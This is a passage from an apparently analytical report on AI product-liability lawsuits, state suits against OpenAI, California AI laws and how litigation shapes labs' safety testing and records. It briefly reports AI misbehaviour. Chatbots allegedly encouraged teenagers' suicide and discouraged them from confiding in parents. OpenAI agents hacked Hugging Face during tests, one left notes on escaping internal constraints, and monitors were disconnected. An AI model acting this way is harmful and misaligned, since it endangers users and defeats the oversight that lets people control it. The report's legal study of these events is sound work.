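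A missing age check is clearly part of a chatbot's design, while a character's opinion about politics is an idea. A model that stays in character when a user mentions suicide is much harder to classify, because the developer shaped that behaviour through training but it appears only as words. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to emphasise features such as age checks, memory and reminders, and companies may find those features the safest to fix.

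Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment. According to a commentary from AEI, a think tank, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE, in its case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticised her analysis as cursory.

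In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned against reading too much into the decision. He thought early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or bring so many lawsuits that they "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

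No court will decide that now, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The parties did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the settlement required any change to the app. The ruling does not bind other courts.

### Raine, safer designs and the cause of a death

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and helped with his plans, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), an announcement from their lawyers, Tech Justice Law.

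The family suing OpenAI over a teenager's suicide proposes an unusually concrete safer design, which is to apply OpenAI's existing blocking technology to conversations about self-harm. That technology already blocked requests for copyrighted material, and the family says OpenAI chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If a jury accepts the comparison, OpenAI will struggle to argue that blocking was technically impossible.

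A feasible safeguard can still do harm. For example, a chatbot service might have a million conversations a day, 1,000 of which involve suicidal planning. Suppose a filter ends conversations when it detects such planning. If it catches 90 percent of those conversations and wrongly interrupts 1 percent of the rest, it would end 900 dangerous conversations and 9,990 others. More than nine in ten interruptions would be mistakes, and some would cut off people who needed to talk.

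A false alarm does much less damage if the system shows a crisis line's number than if it ends the conversation, so a lab can use a more sensitive filter for showing the number. To defend its choice in court, a lab would need tests that measure missed dangers and false alarms under several designs, rather than a single pass rate.

OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit, filed in November 2025, focuses on causation. The company said that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The referrals could show that a safeguard worked, but the family's lawyers could also use them as proof that the system had repeatedly detected a danger and continued the conversation.

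A plaintiff generally does not need to prove that the chatbot was the only cause, and showing that it was a substantial factor may be enough. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieved others of liability, with some exceptions. A user's earlier risk factors for suicide therefore matter to both sides, because they make another cause more plausible but are also something a careful company might have planned for.

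Causation is even harder to prove when the user hurts someone else. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

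Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) discusses it as a defence in the ChatGPT cases. The defence fits a chatbot less well than a message board, because the company's own model writes the replies.

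The protection has limits even for social media. In November 2025, Kuhl ruled that a jury could consider whether "infinite scroll" itself had caused harm, although the feature led users to other people's posts (Claims Journal, 2025).

*Raine* is still pending. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated it with eleven other cases against OpenAI. The lawyers' motion discussed eight of them, five involving deaths and two involving minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July, there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The judge was still planning how to handle them.

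### The states' lawsuits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges, among other claims, that the company concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to families and falsely represented that ChatGPT had gone through adequate safety testing. A lab that exaggerates its tests in advertising could therefore face a consumer-protection claim even where no law requires the tests.

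Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. That is a hundredth of the maximum under California's frontier law, but a consumer case may involve far more violations. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled users, the maximum would be $1 billion. Courts have discretion over such penalties and might count far fewer violations.

The parties have spent much of the case disputing which court should hear it. By July it was in federal court, and Florida wanted it back in state court (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The federal judge sent it back in September because she lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims that relied on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

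On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, still listed the case as undecided in mid-November.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, then exposed them to delusions, bad medical advice and encouragement of violence or suicide. Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

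OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is weak evidence about the few users at most risk, because someone who talks to the chatbot for five hours a day barely affects it.

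The eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Their suits appear to have produced no significant ruling by early December. But Levy reports that Meta agreed in August to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement of similar claims by nearly every state.

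So far, court orders against chatbot makers have been much more limited. In April 2026, a California judge temporarily required OpenAI to keep one man's account blocked after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account.

### What California added

Two California laws about AI lawsuits took effect on January 1, 2026. One of them, AB 316, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

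Without AB 316, a lab might have benefited from building a less predictable model, because it could more easily blame the model for harm. But the law does not make the lab automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another person or company. For example, AB 316 would not bar OpenAI's causation defence in *Raine*.

SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish details of the protocol. The protocol must include a way to refer suicidal users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for minors.

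From July 1, 2027, operators must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The law also requires them to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which should lead them to check how well their detectors work. The law does not set a maximum error rate or require a test before each new model.

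The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety without that kind of check. Two companies with equally vulnerable users could report 10,000 and 2,000 referrals because the first detects more danger or because it raises more false alarms.

The right to sue gives companies a financial reason to follow the protocol. The law sets minimum damages of $1,000 per violation, so a company would owe at least $20 million if 20,000 users each proved an injury from one violation. In a death case, actual damages would probably be far larger than $1,000, so the law would help the family mainly by providing a clearer standard of care.

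SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT because it can remember users and carry on personal conversations, although OpenAI could dispute that the law applies. The protections for minors depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, so a company that estimates its users' ages may take on more duties than one that does not.

### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed

The dates below come from the companies' announcements, except the date for ChatGPT for Teens, which comes from *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

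| Date | Change | Lawsuits and laws | Other explanations | Does the timing point to litigation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI announces crisis pop-ups, stricter models for minors and a reminder after an hour's use | Garcia sues the same day | Press attention; safety work already under way | Strongly for the announcement, less so for the work |
| December 12, 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue that week | Texas opens an investigation the same day; earlier development work | Partly |
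| March 2025 | Character.AI gives parents weekly activity summaries | *Garcia* and the Texas case are pending | The company had promised parental tools in December | Partly |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI announces break reminders | Three weeks before *Raine* | Criticism of an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April | Weakly |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | A month after *Raine* | Letter from 44 attorneys general, federal inquiry, Senate hearing | Strongly for the speed |
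| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard release tests | Two months after *Raine*; two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243 | Research that OpenAI had described before *Raine* | Partly |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI finishes removing open-ended chat for under-18s | *Garcia* and other suits are pending; governor has signed SB 243 | Federal inquiry and a proposed federal ban | Partly |
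| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI begins a wide release of age prediction | Seven more suits in November 2025 | Plans to offer erotica to verified adults | Partly |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Court coordinates twelve cases that month | OpenAI says few users still chose the model | Weakly |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Two months after Florida's suit | Existing teen features; Meta's settlement that month | Unclear |

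#### Age limits and parental controls

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors was the most drastic change. It was a substantial one, because the company gave up a feature those users liked. In announcing the decision in October 2025, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It had obvious legal reasons not to say that a lawsuit had persuaded it, but it was also under real regulatory pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and the day before the announcement, senators proposed banning them for minors.

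The case that litigation led to a change is stronger for OpenAI's parental controls. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said in a post on planned safeguards for people in distress that parental controls would arrive soon. A week later it promised them within a month, and it met that deadline. OpenAI probably could not have designed the controls from scratch in five weeks, so the suit may have made it finish existing work faster.

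But the attorneys general had acted a day before the Raines. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes a letter from 44 of them to OpenAI, Character.AI's rivals and other AI companies. They were responding largely to leaked Meta documents that allowed the company's chatbots to flirt with children. That same week, after a news report about the documents, Meta announced restrictions on its chatbots' conversations with teenagers. It did so without facing a prominent suicide case over its chatbot, so publicity alone can evidently produce a quick change.

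The lawsuits also created some of the pressure from publicity and legislation, because journalists and legislators learned much of what they knew about these deaths from the families' cases. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified to the Senate in September 2025, where Garcia (2025) criticised the way chatbots remember children's private disclosures. She also supported SB 243. Treating publicity, legislation and litigation as separate causes therefore understates the effect of the lawsuits.

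#### Age prediction

OpenAI announced plans for an age-prediction system on September 16, 2025, hours before that Senate hearing. The system estimates whether a person is under 18 based on how they use ChatGPT, and applies stricter settings if so. This helps because a teenager can easily enter a false date of birth.

Litigation or public pressure could explain the timing of the announcement, and a product plan could also explain the later release. In October 2025, Altman said that better age checks would let ChatGPT offer erotica to verified adults. A company that wants to relax its rules for adults needs a way to identify children, even if nobody has sued it. SB 243 is a less likely explanation because its duties to minors apply only to users the operator knows are minors.

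#### Tests for self-harm and emotional reliance

OpenAI has expanded the safety tests it runs before releasing a model. It had long tested for replies that encouraged or assisted self-harm. In October 2025, it added tests for *emotional reliance*, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of other relationships or duties, and for mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. Its November addendum on GPT-5.1 reported results for both.

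OpenAI said that more than 170 mental health experts had helped with this work. It reported that an updated GPT-5 model behaved properly 91 percent of the time in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined proper behaviour, so the figures are better evidence of improvement than of how often the model fails real users.

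Nineteen days before the Raines sued, OpenAI said in its GPT-5 system card that it was researching emotional dependency and working on better ways to measure it. It had also studied emotional use of ChatGPT with the MIT Media Lab earlier in 2025. *Raine* therefore did not start this research, but it may have helped turn the research into a standard release test. SB 243 and public criticism could have done so too.

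*Raine* may have had a clearer influence on tests of long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the suit that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on, and it later reported results for long conversations. Tests of single replies can badly understate the danger of long conversations. A model that gives a dangerous reply 0.5 percent of the time passes 99.5 percent of single-reply tests, but over 200 replies it has about a 63 percent chance of giving at least one dangerous reply, even if it does not get worse over time.

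The dates suggest that lawsuits led companies to finish planned safeguards sooner, rather than teaching them what to test. Most of the changes were to the product around the model, such as accounts, reminders and alerts to parents. Companies can add these features after release, and economic theory predicts that they will do so when liability is moderate and repairs are cheap.

### Harms without a plaintiff

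These lawsuits depend on conditions that might not hold after a catastrophe. In *Raine*, a particular person died, the family can sue, and both sides can read the chat history. OpenAI can also afford to pay damages, though a large enough disaster would exceed what it could pay. Similar cases keep arriving, so OpenAI can learn from one before it faces the next.

Rare catastrophes don't follow this sequence of injury, lawsuit and design change. Before a catastrophe, nobody has an injury to sue over, and afterwards it may be impossible to establish which model contributed, or how much. Families can ask for better responses to suicidal teenagers because they know what went wrong, but they have much less reason to pay for a case about whether a lab tested its model's ability to help someone cause harm with pathogens.

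The states are trying to extend their consumer cases to these larger dangers. Florida's injunction motion cites the Hugging Face breach and other intrusions by OpenAI's agents. Xinhua reports that some of the eight states' demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models shared human values. An injunction can prevent future harm, so the states would not have to wait for a disaster. But they would have to connect developing new models to a violation of consumer law, which is much harder than connecting a false safety claim to the people who relied on it.

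Even when a warning sign has an identifiable victim, ordinary damages may account for little of the danger. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July breach, it could seek the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, but it could not normally recover the cost of a worse attack the same models might have carried out elsewhere.

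## Does fear of lawsuits stop developers from recording risks?

A chatbot company's test records help it answer a negligence claim if they show that it tested for a danger and acted on what it found. But if they show that it found the danger and released the product anyway, they may be the plaintiff's best evidence. A lawyer who worries about that may advise the company to write less down, and the company could then lose much of what it learned from the test.

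### How a test result becomes evidence

Discovery covers anything relevant to the case, within reasonable limits on cost, so a plaintiff suing an AI lab may obtain drafts of a system card or a chat message in which an engineer objects to a release. Judges often order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential, but the plaintiff's lawyers still read the documents and may show them to the jury.

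A company can also owe more in damages if it knew about a risk. In California, a plaintiff can win punitive damages by proving that a company consciously disregarded other people's safety, which is hard to prove if nobody at the company knew about the danger.

The earlier example of a $1 million test shows how this could affect testing. Under strict liability with full recovery, the test saved the developer $3.8 million on average. Suppose it also reveals a minor flaw that would cause $5 million of harm and cost $8 million to fix. A developer that doesn't know about the flaw pays $5 million in damages. A developer that knows and does nothing might owe another $15 million in punitive damages, so it pays $8 million for the fix. Knowing about the flaw therefore costs it $3 million. The test is still worthwhile for the developer if it reveals one such flaw, but not if it reveals two.

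Red-teaming can reveal many minor flaws. A developer worried about lawsuits has less to lose by running the test, fixing any serious flaws and leaving the minor ones out of the written report than by skipping the test. Fear of lawsuits may therefore affect records before it affects testing.

### The rules on evidence

*Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The related *work-product* rule protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a lab can't hide a model's dangerous behaviour by telling its lawyer about it.

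Routine testing rarely qualifies for either protection. After the health insurer Premera Blue Cross suffered a data breach in 2015, it tried to withhold technology audits from the previous two years. The court rejected the attempt because the audits were normal business functions, even though lawyers had supervised them, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). A lab would probably have the same difficulty withholding the capability tests it runs on every new model. It would have a stronger case for withholding a review that its lawyer commissioned solely to check its compliance with SB 53.

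Investigations after an accident are harder to classify. When Capital One discovered in 2019 that it had lost data on 100 million customers, its law firm directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant. A federal court still ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit.

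A company can also lose privilege over a document by sharing it, and courts disagree about whether sharing it with a regulator has this effect. Under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, reports to the government do not waive privilege. SB 53 has no such clause, which gives a lab a reason to send California as little analysis as the law allows.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. Without the rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that plaintiffs would use it as evidence. But a plaintiff can still use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not cover strict-liability claims. The families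 suing OpenAI in San Francisco may therefore be able to use the company's newer safeguards as evidence that the earlier ChatGPT was defective.

Rule 407 also protects repairs more clearly than it protects the reports that recommend them. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that it may not cover recommendations the company didn't follow.

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. Destroying or losing that evidence is called *spoliation*. If a company in federal court deletes electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to the company, or rule against the company outright. The duty to preserve evidence covers only records that exist, so a company does not violate it by never writing a memo.

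Liability for failing to test gives labs a reason to keep records. Under a duty to test like the one the court described in *Borel*, a lab would struggle to convince a jury that it had complied if it had nothing in writing.

### How jurors treat a company that weighed a risk

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. According to Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the jury made the award partly because the company had analysed the risk of fires and the cost of a safer design.

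W. Kip Viscusi, who also co-wrote the 1993 study of liability and research spending, tested whether jurors generally react this way. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service one of several descriptions of a car accident, which differed in whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the manufacturer had systematically compared risks with costs, and even a sound analysis did not make these awards less likely.

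Companies that put a higher value on human life paid more. Suppose a safety improvement would cost $40 million and save ten lives, or $4 million per life. A company that values a life at $1 million would reject it, and so would one that values a life at $3 million, but the second would accept many improvements that the first would not. Viscusi's results suggest that jurors would punish the second company more. *Corporate Risk Analysis* attributes this to anchoring, in which the company's figure becomes a starting point that pulls the award upwards.

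The jurors may have been reasonable. MacCoun wrote in a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, that the result should surprise nobody after the Ford Pinto controversy. Ford had relied on a cost-benefit analysis when it decided against an $11 safety change to each car. Many people think knowingly accepting a stranger's death to save money is worse than overlooking a danger.

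The effect may also be smaller in real trials. The participants did not sit through weeks of evidence, and awards in a later experiment varied with how the company's analysis was presented (Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*). In another comparison, state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors (Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*), and judges can reduce excessive awards.

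Viscusi also co-wrote a book reporting about twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries. Feigenson reviewed the book in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court declined to rely on this research because Exxon had paid for part of it.

AI labs regularly make decisions like the ones Viscusi studied. No model passes every safety test, so someone has to decide whether the remaining failures are acceptable, and OpenAI has committed to documenting its reasons. A plaintiff's lawyer could tell a jury, for example, that OpenAI released its updated GPT-5 model knowing it had failed 9 percent of the difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

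### What lawyers do after a data breach

Schwarcz and colleagues studied more directly how lawsuits affect records. Between 2020 and 2022, they interviewed 69 people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. One lawyer said that the share of cases producing a written report had fallen from about three-quarters before the Capital One ruling to at most a quarter.

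Several lawyers particularly wanted to avoid written recommendations. If an investigator suggests nine improvements and the client makes three, a plaintiff can cite the other six in a lawsuit after the next breach. But without a written list, the company's security staff have less to work from. One investigator said a client might need to block or allow 7,000 internet addresses, which is too many to read aloud. Staff also lose a document that could help them persuade managers to spend money on security.

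Lawyers were more willing to request a report when the company's defences had been good, so companies have the least documentation of the failures they most need to learn from.

Fear of lawsuits had much less effect on testing before a breach, although privilege rarely covers such testing. Most interviewees thought the benefits of finding weaknesses far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would obtain the results. Lawyers sometimes toned down the wording, and one asked investigators to leave an alarming assessment as a draft.

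Schwarcz and colleagues warn that interviews can't establish how common these practices are. Their reassuring finding about earlier testing may also apply less well to AI. A hacked company suffers much of the damage itself, so it has good reason to look for weaknesses whatever its lawyers think. By contrast, a lab that tests whether its model could help someone make a weapon is mainly protecting people outside the company.

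### What is known about AI labs

There appears to be no comparable study of AI labs. Outsiders do not know how often labs' lawyers edit red-teaming reports or ask staff to discuss a problem by phone instead of in writing, or whether either practice became more common after the chatbot lawsuits began.

Some of the closest evidence comes from an antitrust case against Google, whose AI lab is Google DeepMind. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta criticised how far Google had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. The company had trained employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, and its chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours. The case concerned Google's search business, so it is only indirect evidence about how DeepMind's researchers record safety problems.

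Labs disclose some embarrassing findings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex listed six universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported its model's false visa applications to the government. OpenAI also told European regulators about the Hugging Face breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Lawsuits have not stopped these disclosures, but nobody can compare them with any findings that staff decided not to write down.

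### The attorneys general's letter to OpenAI

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, after its models hacked Hugging Face. They said the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve eleven categories of material. These included records of its hacking evaluations, internal reviews of the breach, and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. They warned that OpenAI could face sanctions for spoliation (destroying or failing to preserve evidence) if it did not act immediately.

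OpenAI had reason to take the warning seriously. Florida, one of the fifteen states, was already suing the company, and six of the others sued in October.

The letter also shows how earlier warnings can be used against a company. To argue that OpenAI knew of the risks, the attorneys general cited news reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If nobody at OpenAI had noticed these problems, the company would have been no safer, but the attorneys general would have had less evidence of what it knew.

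The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompted its models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until it showed that it could run such tests in a controlled and responsible way. No court had ordered this. OpenAI would have found it hard to comply without losing important information, because a lab can't reliably tell whether a model could carry out a sophisticated cyberattack without asking it to try, usually with some of its protections off. The attorneys general treated the absence of those protections as part of the problem.

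None of the fifteen represents California, New York or Illinois, the states with frontier AI laws. A lab that promised hacking tests in its California framework and then dropped them to satisfy Iowa could face a penalty in California unless it changed the framework first.

However, much of the letter was about how OpenAI had run the test. The attorneys general wrote that the company had not confirmed that the test environment was isolated, and that it determined its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. A lab can respond to those criticisms by isolating its tests better and watching them more closely, as OpenAI later did.

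Safer tests cost more, and a lab that ran no hacking tests would probably not have received this letter. Attorneys general could reduce this advantage of not testing by asking labs for proof of containment without asking them to stop testing, and by also questioning labs that release powerful models without hacking tests.

### Keeping evidence after an incident

LaRoche (2026) writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, a lab that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to. The law also doesn't require the lab to keep the logs of a model that escaped.

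Logs matter because an AI agent can take many actions before anyone notices. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agent in its technical report, according to the attorneys general. Without detailed logs, investigators would struggle to work out how an agent had escaped or which other systems it had entered.

The ordinary duty to preserve evidence only partly fills this gap. It begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and by then routine deletion may have removed the logs. If an incident harms no one outside the company, the duty may never begin.

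### How states could protect safety records

| Remedy | Does it encourage candid records? | Can an injured person still use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory records | It ensures that basic records exist, but staff may still avoid frank opinions | Yes |
| Confidential reports to the state | Somewhat, if labs trust the state to protect them | Usually, by requesting the lab's own copy |
| Limits on use in court | Yes | Only in part, so access to the raw evidence matters |
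| Credit for testing | Yes, if the lab can expect to benefit | Yes, but the lab has a stronger defence |

California's SB 1047, which nearly became law, would have required developers to keep their safety protocols, including records of revisions, for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. The attorney general could have seen the unredacted version. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends specifying which data labs must preserve and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents. Preservation rules work better for computer logs, which software can save automatically, than for opinions, because an engineer who knows that the company must keep every memo may write fewer of them.

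Confidentiality can encourage labs to report problems to officials. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but this does not limit their use in court. GovAI also recommends trying *safe harbours*, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

In aviation, federal law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of damages suits but lets plaintiffs use its investigators' factual reports. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar compromise for cyberattacks. A new legal privilege would protect material from a company's response to a breach, even if the company shared it with regulators or insurers. In return, companies would have to disclose standard technical evidence, such as server logs. The privilege would not cover security testing done before the breach, because the interviews gave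 little sign that lawsuits discouraged such testing.

If a state applied this to AI, a lab could write a frank account of why its agent escaped, and the victim could still get the agent's logs. Plaintiffs could also still get records of the tests the lab ran before the incident, so the proposal would do little to reduce any reluctance to keep those records.

Giving developers credit for testing would address that reluctance more directly. SB 813 lets a jury decide how much weight to give an outside assessment, but Viscusi's participants did not reward companies even for sound analysis. A legislature could instead bar punitive damages when a lab has tested thoroughly, recorded the results and promptly fixed the serious problems. In the worked example, the developer could then leave the minor flaw unfixed and pay $5 million in damages, the same as if it had never found it.

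But this would also let labs knowingly leave a dangerous flaw in place whenever paying damages would cost less than the repair, much as Ford did with the Pinto. If victims recovered only a tenth of their losses, a developer would pay $5 million for a flaw that caused $50 million of harm, so it would save money by not making an $8 million repair. The legislature would therefore need to define "serious" by the harm a flaw could do to other people rather than by what the lab expected to pay.

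## Would the labs have done the same without state law?

State laws that require or reward safety testing may only produce work that labs would have done anyway. The leading labs had safety frameworks well before SB 53 took effect, so a framework dated 2026 is weak evidence that the law changed anything. Crediting SB 53 with a change requires estimating what the same lab would have done without it, which is hard because several other pressures were acting on these few companies.

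### Other pressures on the same labs

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and transparency. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compared those commitments with what the companies had publicly done. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and Meta, each scored at least 60 percent. Nobody was assigned to monitor the commitments, and much of what the companies did remains unclear from public information.

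At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Twelve have published one. Most of the other eight probably don't train models large enough for SB 53 to cover, so the law may have required very few companies without a framework to publish one.

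However, the existing frameworks were often thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere's lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria were demanding because the researchers adapted them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These scores would be a useful baseline for scoring the same companies again in 2027.

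European law was the strongest competing influence. The EU's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, five months before SB 53 took effect. Most leading American labs signed its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a lab with $60 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.8 billion, or 1,800 times California's maximum for one violation. California, however, could seek fines from January 2026, seven months before the Commission could.

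The federal government asked AI labs to let it test their models but did not require it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. CSIS reports that the White House considered requiring these evaluations but settled for a voluntary scheme in June.

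Customers and insurers may also ask for test results, and a lab that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks to investors, who can sue if the description is misleading. These pressures could be strong. But contracts and insurance applications are mostly private, and there appears to be little public evidence of how much testing these pressures have led to.

### What SB 53 requires that Europe does not

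The duties that no other rule imposes are the best place to look for an effect of state law.

| SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary practice before 2026 | What only state law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on catastrophic risk | Send a framework to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where needed to manage risk | Twelve companies had published one | Publication of the framework itself, with limited redactions |
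| Publish a report with each new model | Send a report to the AI Office; publish a summary where needed | System cards, of uneven quality | Publication by the day of release |
| Disclose the role of outside evaluators | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Some labs used them | Nothing; the Code is stricter |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | No common system | Notice to US authorities, including the 24-hour notice |
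| Justify material changes to the framework within 30 days | Explain changes to the AI Office | Some changelogs and announcements | A public justification by a fixed deadline |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Assess risks during development, but send no separate regular summary | Rare | The summaries |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Follow EU whistleblower law | Company policies | A right for California staff to sue over retaliation |
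| Follow the published framework or face a penalty | Fines for breaking the AI Act | No legal penalty specific to frameworks | A state penalty for breaking the lab's own promise |

In most other respects the EU asks for more. Its main duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and cover risks such as large-scale manipulation. The Code lets a lab skip outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough or the lab can't find qualified evaluators. It also requires a report within ten days of a single death and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face breach, which fell below California's reporting threshold.

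If a lab began using more outside evaluators in 2026, the Code is a more plausible cause than SB 53. SB 53 is the more plausible cause if the lab began writing quarterly summaries of internal risks, but those summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether they led to any new tests.

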